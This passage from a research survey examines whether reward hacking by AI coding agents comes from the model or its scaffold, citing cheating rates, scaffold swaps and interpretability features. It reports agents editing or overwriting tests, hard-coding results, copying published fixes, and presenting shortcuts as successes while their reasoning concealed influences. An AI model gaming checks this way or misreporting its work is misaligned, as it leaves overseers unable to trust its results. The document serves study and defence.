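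Every model hacked less when instructed to play fairly and avoid hacks, though some hacking remained. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less when told this. The counts don't show what a model was trying to do, because opening the answer file counts as a hack even if the model was only exploring. The Wordle prompt also had no rule against opening other files.

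### When the loop adds little

Some hacking hardly depends on repeated feedback. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. It told agents to follow the specification and to stop if they found a flawed test, so any program that passed every test had to involve cheating. On one set of software-repair tasks, the models cheated in 33% of cases on average when they could submit only once, and in 38% when they could submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed.

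These agents could read the test files, which gave them much of the information that a score would provide. They could see what output a contradictory test required without failing it first. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, although the agents also did worse on the original tasks.

This suggests that the loop is likely to matter when the first context doesn't reveal both what will score well and how to achieve it, because the model then has to learn this from the feedback. A model that has this information from the start can hack immediately. In the checklist task, nothing in the prompt suggested that a false report would earn the higher reward. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model couldn't know which wrong answers the evaluator would accept until it saw a failed test. A loop may therefore matter less for a model that is good at guessing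 what an evaluator rewards, and training on similar tasks could make a model better at guessing.

### Was the hack in the network all along?

The model's weights don't change during the loop, so whatever it writes on its fifth turn, it would be equally likely to write on its first if given the same context. One could argue from this that the feedback is only an elaborate prompt, which elicits something the model could already do.

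Whether this is right depends on what "could already do" means. A network has the capability to hack if it would probably hack in at least one context. Its tendency to hack is how often it hacks in a particular kind of context, such as a new task with no history. Realized optimization is how far the whole system raises the score in a run. These three can differ a great deal. In *Countdown-Code*, two small Qwen models exploited a loophole almost every time when they were trained with a prompt that described it. When the researchers removed the description, the same models almost never exploited the loophole, although they still had the capability, so their tendency to hack depended on a few sentences of text.

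The elicitation view is right about capability, because a loop can't make a network write something that no context would lead it to write. But some context would lead it to write almost any text, as with best-of-N, so this doesn't explain why one system hacks and another doesn't. Wahi similarly separates the behaviours a system can reach from those its search finds. In the checklist task, the context that led to the false report consisted of the model's own attempts and reflections, along with the rewards that the scaffold returned. No person wrote that context, and producing it was part of the search.

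A better test of the elicitation view is whether the content of the feedback affects which hack appears. If any sign of failure would have led to the same hack, the feedback only triggered it. If the hack changes to fit whatever the evaluator rewards, the feedback has supplied information that the weights didn't contain.

By this test, the checklist result looks a lot like elicitation. Every honest report received the same −1, and there was only one alternative to try, so a bare "try again" might have worked as well. The swapped-test result is harder to explain as elicitation. GPT-5's weights gave it a general tendency to trust test results, but they held no information about which tests the researchers had swapped, so the feedback determined which mistake it made. Its programs moved towards the wrong answers when it was shown the swapped tests and back again when it was shown valid ones.

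### Removing the feedback

Researchers can remove or change the feedback in several ways, which test different things. A single attempt lacks the score, the history and the extra attempts, so comparing it with a loop can't show which of them mattered. Giving the author and the judge different histories, as in the essay experiment, leaves the scores in place and changes only the context each role has. Replacing wrong test results with valid ones keeps the number of turns and the message format the same, which makes it the most informative of these comparisons. Shuffling the scores would be informative too, because the model would still see its past attempts but the scores would no longer indicate which attempts were better.

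If removing the feedback stops the hacking, the feedback was necessary in that system. This doesn't show that the scaffold was the optimizer, because retraining the model can stop the same hacking while the feedback continues, as it largely did for Qwen3 8B. If hacking continues without feedback, feedback may still make it more frequent, as in ImpossibleBench.

Zhong and colleagues also tried leaving the feedback in place but telling agents that they could end the run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for human review. Agents that carried on would have received the same failing results as before. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software-repair tasks still fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The same change to the scaffold had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

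## What happens when the model is swapped and the scaffold kept, or the reverse?

The most direct way to compare how much the model and the scaffold contribute to hacking is to swap one and keep the other. A complete swap experiment runs at least two models in each of two scaffolds, with the same tasks and evaluator. If the hack rate follows the model across scaffolds, that supports the view that the optimizer is in the model. If it follows the scaffold across models, selection or feedback is a more likely cause. The scaffold may also affect one model more than another, a statistical interaction.

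*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) measures the interaction between model and scaffold as a difference of differences. If δ(m) = score(s_1, m) − score(s_2, m) is the advantage of scaffold s_1 over s_2 with model m, the interaction is δ(m_1) − δ(m_2), which is zero if s_1 has the same advantage with both models. On a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, one scaffold solved 95 more tasks than another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44 tasks. Six of the nine interactions in the study were statistically significant. These scores are pass rates, not hack rates, but they make it risky to assume that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model.

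Most published hack rates, such as those in *CheatBench* (2026), can't reveal an interaction, because they cover each model in only one scaffold.

### A different wrapper around the same instructions

*BAITBENCH* includes one of the few deliberate scaffold swaps. Its agents edit a program that makes predictions from a table of data, trying to improve its score on a public test set. In one task, records from the same source, such as a user, appear in both the training data and the public test set. Each source has a random offset that nothing else in the data predicts. An agent can learn the real relationship or look up each source's earlier values. The lookup improves the public score but is useless on a hidden test set, which contains only new sources.

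On average, two language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven agents as hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's low rate partly reflects low effort, since more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the rest, the rate was 46.8%.

Most of the hacking agents showed some awareness of a problem. In 92.4% of the runs that both judges called hacking, the agent's own text raised at least a general concern, such as overfitting. In 59.3%, the agent identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. It explicitly questioned validity in only 16.6%, and more often presented the shortcut as a success.

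The researchers then reran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, instead of Codex and Claude Code. They matched each run to an earlier one with the same data and prompt. With every combination of task, data size and prompt weighted equally, the hack rate rose 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 (95% interval −3.8 to +13.2) and fell 4.2 points for Sonnet 4.6 (−11.4 to +3.3). Neither change is statistically significant, and an effect of more than 15 points is very unlikely for either model.

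A moderate interaction is still possible. The two changes differ by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +20 if the estimates are independent. The gap between the two models was about 20 points in their native scaffolds and 9 points in OpenCode. This comparison is rough because the matched runs aren't the same for both models, but the experiment can't rule out that the scaffolds accounted for a good part of the gap.

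The swap also left an important part of the scaffold unchanged. In both versions, the agent was instructed to "LOOP FOREVER" by editing the program, running the evaluator and keeping each change only if the score improved, and never to stop to ask whether to continue. No code enforced this loop, so it depended on the instructions. The experiment therefore shows that changing the tool wrapper made little difference while the instruction to iterate on the score stayed the same, but not what would happen without that instruction. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that hacking attempts increased when models were prompted to keep working without stopping.

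Other changes to the text in *BAITBENCH* affected some models much more than others. A rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data lowered GPT-5.4's hack rate by 24.4 points and left Kimi K2.5's unchanged. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, although that could be chance. Roth and colleagues varied how the prompt described the opponent in two-player games, but the hack rate depended mainly on which model was playing.

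Gabor and colleagues also ran the same models in more than one scaffold. GPT-5 hacked at similar rates in Codex and in Inspect, an open-source scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked at similar rates in Claude Code and Inspect on most problems, but more often in Inspect on problems whose tests rejected some correct answers. There were only nine of these problems, so one extra hack changes the rate by 11 percentage points. The set-ups also differed in reasoning settings, how many failed tests the agent saw at once and how the researchers detected hacks. Gabor and colleagues warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

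### A scaffold in which neither model hacked

Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026) found a much larger scaffold effect in *DeltaML-Bench*. They gave agents 48 published machine-learning papers with their code and data, and asked them to improve on each paper's main result. They tested two models, each with two scaffolds. The Modular scaffold, adapted from METR's, manages the model's history, checks its outputs and runs its tools. The researchers' own ARG scaffold adds a tree search that keeps promising solutions, prompts the model to reflect on failures and chooses what stays in the context. The table gives the share of runs that an audit flagged as gaming the task.

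| Model | Modular, 6 hours | ARG, 6 hours | Modular, 12 hours | ARG, 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 0% | 47.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 10.9% | 0% | 9.4% | 0% |

The model and the scaffold both mattered. Sonnet 4 gamed the task about three times as often as GPT-5 in the Modular scaffold at six hours, but in ARG the choice of model made no difference.

Hacking fell with ARG, even though a search that keeps promising solutions can also keep exploits. ARG may have helped the agents succeed honestly, leaving them less reason to cheat. This would fit GPT-5, whose success rate in the six-hour runs rose from 9.4% to 33.9%. It doesn't explain why Sonnet 4's gaming fell from 47.9% to zero in the 12-hour runs, because its success rate also fell slightly, from 22.9% to 19.8%.

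The audit may also have favoured ARG. It checked for saved models and training logs as well as hard-coded results, so a scaffold that routinely saves models and logs would pass more often even if its agents were no more honest. Moukpe and colleagues didn't estimate how many hacks the audit missed or how many honest runs it flagged. They also didn't remove ARG's parts one at a time, so it isn't clear whether the search, the reflection or the memory was responsible.

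More elaborate scaffolds don't generally reduce cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared a minimal scaffold with a fuller one on tasks altered so that agents could pass only by cheating. On software repair, the fuller scaffold increased both honest performance on the original tasks and cheating on the altered ones. On shorter programming problems, most models (o3 was the main exception) also cheated more with the fuller scaffold, sometimes even though they solved fewer of the original problems.

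Studies of other behaviour disagree about how well scaffold effects carry over between models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the same scaffold could make one model more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) and another less so. The average effect across models could then be close to zero even if the scaffold strongly affected each one.

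### Three search strategies

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested each of three coding agents with each of three search strategies. The measure was again the gap between a program's pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

The strategies determine which version of the program the agent works on next and which one the scaffold returns. Linear keeps revising a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also follows a single chain of revisions, but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE is the tree search from the lookup-table run.

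The best strategy depended on the agent. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and did better on the held-out tests with the other two strategies. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points whichever strategy it used.

For Codex, this is some evidence that selection adds to hacking, because Autoresearch differs from Linear mainly in keeping the highest scorer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the model, because Codex and Claude Code each combine a company's model with that company's tools, while OpenCode ran several other models. A difference between Codex and OpenCode could come from the model, the inner scaffold or both.

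Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search strategy affects hacking less than the model's capability does. That may be right on average, but a strategy that helps one agent and harms another can have a small average effect and still matter a lot to anyone using either agent.

### From ten steps to a hundred

A scaffold also controls how long the search runs. In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the same team had three models optimize 43 small programs for graphics processors. The agent could see how fast each program ran by itself, but not how fast a whole neural network trained when it used the program. A run counted as hacking if the visible speed improved and the hidden one didn't.

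The hack rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper also describes these figures as the difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one. The weights didn't change, so the increase came from the longer search. But the search both kept high-scoring programs and had the model build on them, so the result doesn't separate selection from feedback. Part of the rise may also have a less worrying cause, which is that tasks with no visible gain after 10 steps couldn't yet count as hacks.

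The team then changed the scaffold to make the model criticise its own work. From time to time, the scaffold gave the model the history of its search and a prompt to check whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If the model flagged an exploit, later prompts included that warning. The table shows the hack rates on these programs and on ten harder algorithm-design tasks.

| When the model reviewed its work | Graphics programs | Algorithm design |
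|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, for no obvious reason, so some of this variation is probably noise. Reviewing after each improvement had the lowest hack rate on the graphics programs and the highest on algorithm design. The effect also depended on the model, and GPT-5.1-Codex benefited most. Self-critique gives the model a chance to notice an exploit, but the search still rewards the visible score.

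### Blocking access to the answer

Cursor's main experiment changed what the scaffold let an agent access. SWE-bench tasks come from real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so an agent can sometimes find the published fix instead of working one out. Cursor's strict scaffold removes the project's history and blocks internet access except to sites for installing packages.

On SWE-bench Pro, the strict scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. It lowered the newer Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points at maximum reasoning effort, from 87.1% to 73.0%, so the scaffold's effect differed by at least 13 points between the two versions. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. A language model audited 731 of Opus 4.8's runs and classified 57% as looking up the fix online and 9% as looking it up in the project's history.

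This interaction doesn't show that the standard scaffold did any of the optimizing. If one scaffold makes a hack impossible, the models can differ in how often they use it only in the other scaffold. The standard scaffold provided an internet connection, and the model used it to look for an answer. In best-of-N, by contrast, the scaffold itself raises the score by choosing among outputs.

The drop in score is also only an indirect measure of hacking, because blocking the internet stops an agent from reading documentation as well as from copying fixes. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, which suggests that the tasks rarely require the internet, but a newer model may use documentation more. Cursor has an interest in the result, since it sells coding tools and prefers benchmarks built from private code, including its own. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which the company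 has little reason to exaggerate.

Even for the same model, the drop varied with reasoning effort, though not steadily. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort, which is two levels above high. A person or the scaffold usually sets the reasoning effort, so an experimenter who swaps scaffolds should hold it constant.

### Hacking or inability?

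The results of *SpecBench* and Cursor's test seem to conflict on which models hack more. In *SpecBench*, nearly all the models pass the visible tests, but weaker models do worse on the held-out tests, so the gap between their two scores is larger. In Cursor's test, newer Claude models' scores drop more than older ones' when the scaffold blocks the answers, although Jain didn't find the same increase in GPT models.

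This is probably because the two tests measure different things. To copy a published fix, an agent has to realise that one exists and find it, and more capable models are better at this. An agent produces a gap in *SpecBench* just by building features that work separately but fail together, which a weak model can do even when it is attempting the task as intended.

A gap between visible and held-out test results is, by itself, poor evidence of optimizing. In Gabor and colleagues' study, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The researchers classified seven as hacks and three as partial solutions that relied on rules of thumb. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Claude Code's rule-of-thumb solutions passed both sets of tests.

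A second C compiler shows that a gap between visible and held-out scores can arise without optimizing for the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 built it under human supervision, using a different test suite and not *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. Zhao and colleagues treat this as hacking of the test suite used in development, which contained only valid programs. But a programmer who forgot about invalid programs would leave the same gap.

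Adding tests can help tell these causes apart. Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features, and left the held-out tests unchanged. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could make the features work together once the score depended on it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agents struggled to satisfy the extra tests. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, which suggests the agents were unable to make the features work together.

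An experimenter could also have the same agent write the program from the specification alone. If this program did about as well on the held-out tests as one written with the visible tests, the agent's limited ability would be enough to explain its failures. If it did better, working towards the visible score would have made the program worse. The lookup-table run contains a comparison of this kind, because the search replaced a partly working compiler with the table.

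### Can we divide the cause between the model and the scaffold?

Suppose a company replaces its model and its scaffold in the same week, and the hack rate rises from 5% to 60%. To find out why, an engineer tests the old model with the new scaffold and the new model with the old scaffold.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 5% |
| New model | 5% | 60% |

Neither change has any effect by itself. The interaction is (60 − 5) − (5 − 5) = 55 points, which is the entire rise.

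The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, still gives each change a share. It averages what each change adds across every order in which the company could have made them. Whether the company replaces the model or the scaffold first, the first change adds nothing and the second adds 55 points, so each change's share is 27.5 points.

The shares add up correctly, but they are a misleading guide to what would happen if one change were undone. Bringing back the old model would cut the hack rate from 60% to 5%, not to the 32.5% suggested by the new model's 27.5-point share. Restoring the old scaffold instead would have the same effect, so undoing either change removes the entire rise. A study that reported only average effects would have the same problem, because the new model's average effect over the two scaffolds is also 27.5 points.

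A change in the hack rate can be clearly divided between the model and the scaffold when swapping each one adds the same amount whether or not the other has been swapped. Suppose the hack rate were 5% with neither change, 25% with only the new model, 40% with only the new scaffold and 60% with both. The new model would add 20 points with either scaffold, and the new scaffold would add 35 with either model. It would then make sense to attribute 20 points of the 55-point increase to the model, because the order of the swaps wouldn't matter.

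Whether the effects add up in this way can depend on the scale. Suppose the new model raised the hack rate from 1% to 4% in the old scaffold and from 10% to 40% in the new one. The rate would quadruple in both scaffolds, so there would be no interaction when measured in ratios. But the increase would be 3 percentage points in the old scaffold and 30 in the new one. Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many more hacked programs customers will receive.

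The six-hour results from *DeltaML-Bench* resemble the first invented example. Moving from GPT-5 in ARG to Claude Sonnet 4 in Modular raises the rate from zero to 33.3%. Shapley values split this increase into 11.2 points for the model and 22.1 for the scaffold. But changing the model added nothing in ARG and 22.4 points in Modular, so 11.2 doesn't describe the model's effect in either scaffold. Using ratios doesn't help, because both rates in ARG are zero.

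The shares attributed to the model and the scaffold also depend on what each is swapped for. In Cursor's test, Opus 4.8 looks prone to hacking compared with Opus 4.6 but not compared with Composer 2.5, which lost even more points. An experiment can measure the model's share only by comparing the model with another one.

Even when the model and scaffold interact, a specific change has a definite effect. An engineer who wants to know how much the hack rate would fall if she restored the old model and kept the new scaffold needs to compare only two of the four cells. To learn whether the answer would be different in another scaffold, she has to measure the interaction. With equal numbers of runs in the four cells, that takes about four times as many runs as measuring the model's average effect with the same precision.

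## What can interpretability find if part of the optimizing happens outside the network?

Swapping a model or a scaffold shows how the hack rate changes, but not what the network computes when it hacks. Interpretability researchers study that computation directly. As a network reads or writes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to things like a plan or an expectation of failure.

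Researchers commonly treat such a pattern as a direction. They average the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, subtract one average from the other, and measure how far new activations point along the result. They can also add or subtract the direction while the model is running, which is called steering, to see whether its behaviour changes.

### What each answer predicts

If the network is responsible for the lookup-table compiler, some feature of its activations should differ between runs in which the model goes on to write a table and runs in which it writes a real compiler. The difference should appear before the table does, and it should also appear when the same model runs in another scaffold. Subtracting the feature should lower the hack rate. If a feature rises before hacks but subtracting it doesn't change the hack rate, it may only reflect the situation that led to the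 hacks.

If best-of-N selection is responsible for the reward hacking, the network may contain no sign of intent. The scaffold picks a draft after the model has finished writing, so a table that the model wrote by mistake involved the same activations whether the scaffold returns it or discards it. An investigator would learn more from the evaluator and the selection rule. For example, in the program search by Poudel and colleagues, the evaluator never checked how much data a program kept, and nobody could have discovered this by examining the language model.

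If the hack depends on the whole loop, each part may contain only some of the explanation. The activations might represent that the current approach is failing, while only the transcript shows which test failed and what output it required. A memory file might contain a trick from an earlier task. A feature that predicts hacking in one loop could therefore stop predicting it when the scaffold returns different feedback.

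### A feature that rises before a hack

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, but the test lists all shared a mathematical property, so it wrote a fast shortcut that didn't work for lists in general. The researchers had used stories about desperate characters to find a direction in the model's activations for the concept "desperate". Activation along this direction rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed. Across similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased hacking and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

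In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on three open-weight models. They had the models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, in which the task went either well or badly. None of the stories involved hacking. The difference in activations between the stories where the task went well and those where it went badly gave them a direction they call task badness.

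They then ran Qwen3.6-27B on a task from ImpossibleBench, where contradictory tests make honest success impossible, and compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that didn't. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations over the ten turns before the first edit to a test file. In the honest runs, it rose by only 0.2%. If one cheating run and one honest run were picked at random, the cheating run would have the larger rise about 77% of the time. However, an alarm set at the level at which cheating runs typically cheated would also have gone off in 73% of the honest runs.

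Steering had a much larger effect. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted task badness at several strengths, measured as a share of the activations' size.

| Strength of subtraction | Runs that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 12.5% | 83% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 37.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

The last result is misleading because a model that can't detect failure has no reason to cheat. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, the model repeatedly claimed that a test had passed, even straight after a message saying the test had failed. At 25%, the model still detected that the tests contradicted each other, and its scores on general benchmarks were stable.

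Other directions had less effect at 25%. Subtracting "desperation" lowered cheating to 64%, and subtracting a direction for impossible tasks lowered it to 80%. A random direction made no difference, but subtracting "nostalgia", which has no obvious connection with coding, lowered cheating to 83%. Some of the effect may therefore not be specific to failure.

This is good evidence that something in Qwen's activations influences whether it cheats. It is weaker evidence about how much of the model's ordinary cheating this feature causes, because the feature's natural rise before a hack was only about a tenth of the 25% dose. The scaffold also affected the result, because steered runs that didn't cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. With a higher limit, some might have cheated later.

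### The same feature in other models and tasks

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also gave Qwen programming problems that it could solve honestly, along with a forbidden function that returned the answer. Task badness again rose before the hacks, but there were only five hacks. This is some evidence that the feature predicts hacking in more than one setting, although both the tasks and the scaffold changed. A cleaner test would run the model on the same tasks in two scaffolds.

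In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting task badness on an ImpossibleBench task lowered cheating from 42% to 20%. Steering had no effect on a CheatBench task where the agent could open a competitor's finished work. Most of the runs that cheated opened the file after at most one rejection, before many failures could accumulate. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the model didn't regard opening the file as a violation because the instructions were ambiguous. If so, a developer who monitored only task badness would miss this kind of hack.

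In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that hacked, so it didn't distinguish them. Subtracting it still lowered hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. This could happen if failure makes cheating possible in every run but something else determines which runs cheat. Subtracting a feature can therefore reduce hacking even if the feature is a poor predictor of it.

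### Training a model against a feature

If a feature contributes to hacking, a developer might want to train the model not to use it. Wu and Tang tried this in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) with two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B. During reinforcement learning on programming problems, the models could overwrite the function that tested their programs, although no prompt told them to.

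At first, both models wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They then went back to attempting honest solutions, which rarely earned the full reward. Finally, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, the models returned to hacking sooner.

Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. The models' average score along this direction rose with the hack rate when they could overwrite the tests and stayed flat when they couldn't. When a hack was compared with another attempt, the hack scored higher along this direction about 97% of the time. Along directions for wordiness, formality and code style, the hack scored higher 51% to 57% of the time, close to chance. The shortcut direction hardly changed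 during training, so the models seem to have started with a concept of shortcuts and learned to take them more often.

However, the 97% figure doesn't show that the models planned to hack. Wu and Tang scored whole attempts, including the rewritten tests in the hacking attempts. The network may have represented the text as a shortcut only after writing it. Measuring the direction just before the model starts to rewrite the tests would help rule this out.

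Wu and Tang then reduced the training reward for attempts with above-average shortcut scores. This suppressed hacking more reliably than removing the direction from the activations while the model wrote its attempts. But the penalty could also train the model to hack without activating the direction. Suppose two hacks both earn the full 3.5 points, but the first has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average and the second is below average. At the strength Wu and Tang used, the subtractive version of the penalty takes 2 points from the first hack and none from the second, so training would favour the hack that the direction doesn't detect. A developer who trains against one feature should therefore monitor with a different one.

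### Features that follow the feedback

Task badness is a pattern in the network, but the information that raises it can come from the scaffold. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues showed models failing test output, followed by a sentence saying that the fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at about ten, but didn't rise in the same way with M. The models hadn't made these earlier attempts, so the sentence alone was enough to raise task badness. A developer without access to the weights might therefore be able to reduce hacking by changing how the scaffold reports failures.

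In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the full paper on the Claude experiments, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the network's activity. The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing. The model can still track earlier states by attending to earlier parts of its context. If pressure carries over between turns this way, a scaffold could weaken it by deleting or summarising old failures.

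The meaning of these vectors is also uncertain. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the "desperate" vector may be a proxy for a situation that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as an agent running out of options. One of Peiris's examples comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model tried to prove an unprovable statement, then fell when it settled on a trivial substitute. Activation of the vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

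Peiris considers this a problem for the emotional interpretation because the model had achieved nothing. But satisfaction would make sense if the model believed its proof was right, so the example doesn't settle the question. A more practical concern is that a monitor that checks only for distress could miss destructive actions. In other episodes Peiris discusses, positive emotion vectors increased such actions and negative ones reduced them.

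Peiris proposes analysing the failure episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features. If features associated with hacking became active before "desperate" rose or at the same time, Peiris would conclude that desperation merely accompanies the situation that leads to the hack. Desperation could still be one of several causes, since steering with the "desperate" vector does change the hack rate.

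In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied a feature whose meaning depends on earlier feedback. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. They compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after a paragraph satisfied the rule, in attempts made after the assistant had worked the rule out. The difference gave them a "value" direction, meant to represent whether the model is on the right track.

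This direction also distinguished text before that point from text after it for 25 rules not used to build it, though the difference in position within the paragraph may have made this easier. Results on other tasks don't have this problem. Activation along the direction was generally higher for correct code than for corrupted versions, and increasing it made the model less likely to correct itself on maths problems.

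The same direction applies whether the rule requires a dash or a metaphor. A researcher who measured it without reading the conversation could tell that the model was on track but not what it was trying to achieve, because only the transcript contains the feedback that identified the rule. Training can also affect this direction. After Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, that word had the highest value among the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. The researcher therefore can't tell from a high value alone whether the standard of success came from the context or the weights, but could find out by reversing the scores in the context and checking whether the value reversed too.

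Jiang and colleagues didn't measure hacking, and their value direction may not be closely related to task badness. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built their own value direction, which was almost unrelated to task badness, perhaps because they built the two in different ways.

### Plans that may move into the text

An agent's plan can also become harder to find in its activations after the agent writes down its reasoning. Arghal and colleagues, who found in behavioural tests that a useless key distracted GPT-OSS-20B, also examined the model's activations before and after it reasoned about each move. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict facts from activations, to identify the agent's position, the goal's position and the agent's planned moves.

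Before the reasoning, the activations contained a rough map of the grid and information about several future moves. Afterwards they contained less of both and more information about the next move. The map was encoded non-linearly, so a researcher who looked only for simple directions might have missed it.

One explanation is that the plan had moved into the written reasoning, where the model could refer back to it. Arghal and colleagues found that, after reasoning, the model assigned its chosen move a probability close to 1, which suggests that the reasoning had largely settled the choice. Alternatively, the model may have dropped the longer plan because it needed only one move. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing the written plan and seeing whether the move changed with it.

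This task had no flawed score to exploit, and recovering a plan from the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. Still, a researcher who examined a coding agent's activations only as it edited a test file might find little more than the next edit, because the reason for the edit could be several pages earlier in the transcript.

### Reading the transcript, memory and messages

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In a coupled system, the transcript also contains information that was never in the weights, such as scores and the text of each failed test. In Chen and colleagues' shopping-trolley problem, for example, a reviewer with the transcript could see that the model changed the rules just after receiving a wrong test result.

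Memory files and messages between agents can carry a hack beyond the conversation that produced it. An agent may follow a note it wrote during an earlier task, or copy a trick from another agent. An investigator therefore needs the earlier versions of each file and a record of what changed it and when. She can then rerun the task repeatedly with one entry removed. If the hack disappears, the entry was necessary in that system, even if the network's tendencies also contributed.

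Written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. When Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate", the model cheated more, but in some cases its reasoning still looked calm and methodical. The Mythos Preview system card also describes cases where the model was aware of a grader without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading it. The scores, tool results and file changes in the transcript are less affected because the scaffold records them, and they remain useful as long as the agent can't alter the record.

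### Reading the scorer

If selection is responsible, the investigator needs to know why the evaluator scored the exploit above the alternatives. She can read the code if the evaluator is a test suite, but a reward model is another neural network, so she needs interpretability methods for it too.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapts such methods to reward models. Many of these models compute their score as

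r = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at the end of the network, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Each layer adds its own contributions to h, so the score is a sum of one term for each component. An analyst could look for the largest terms and conclude that those components explain the score. This is called linear attribution.

Nadaf compared linear attribution with a causal test called patching. For a pair of answers, one preferred to the other, the researcher replaces a component's activations on one answer with those from the other and measures how much the reward model's score changes. If attribution identified the components that matter, the two methods would rank them similarly. Agreement is measured on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In tests on about 695 pairs of answers per model, the average was −0.256 for the reward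 model Skywork and −0.027 for another, ArmoRM.

Suppose an early component adds nothing to the score directly, but a later component uses its output to add 3 points. Attribution assigns all 3 points to the later component, although replacing the early one would also remove them. Conversely, patching a component that adds 3 points has no effect if another component compensates for the change. Nadaf suggests that such redundancy may explain the disagreement.

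These were ordinary pairs of answers, not exploits that best-of-N had selected. Even so, a chart of the largest contributions doesn't reliably explain why a reward model overrated something. The investigator should change the component she suspects and check whether the exploit loses its advantage. Gui and colleagues also tested a cause by changing it, but more simply. They gave a reward model the same answers in different formats, which doesn't require access to the model's activations.

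### A test that compares all drafts with the selected ones

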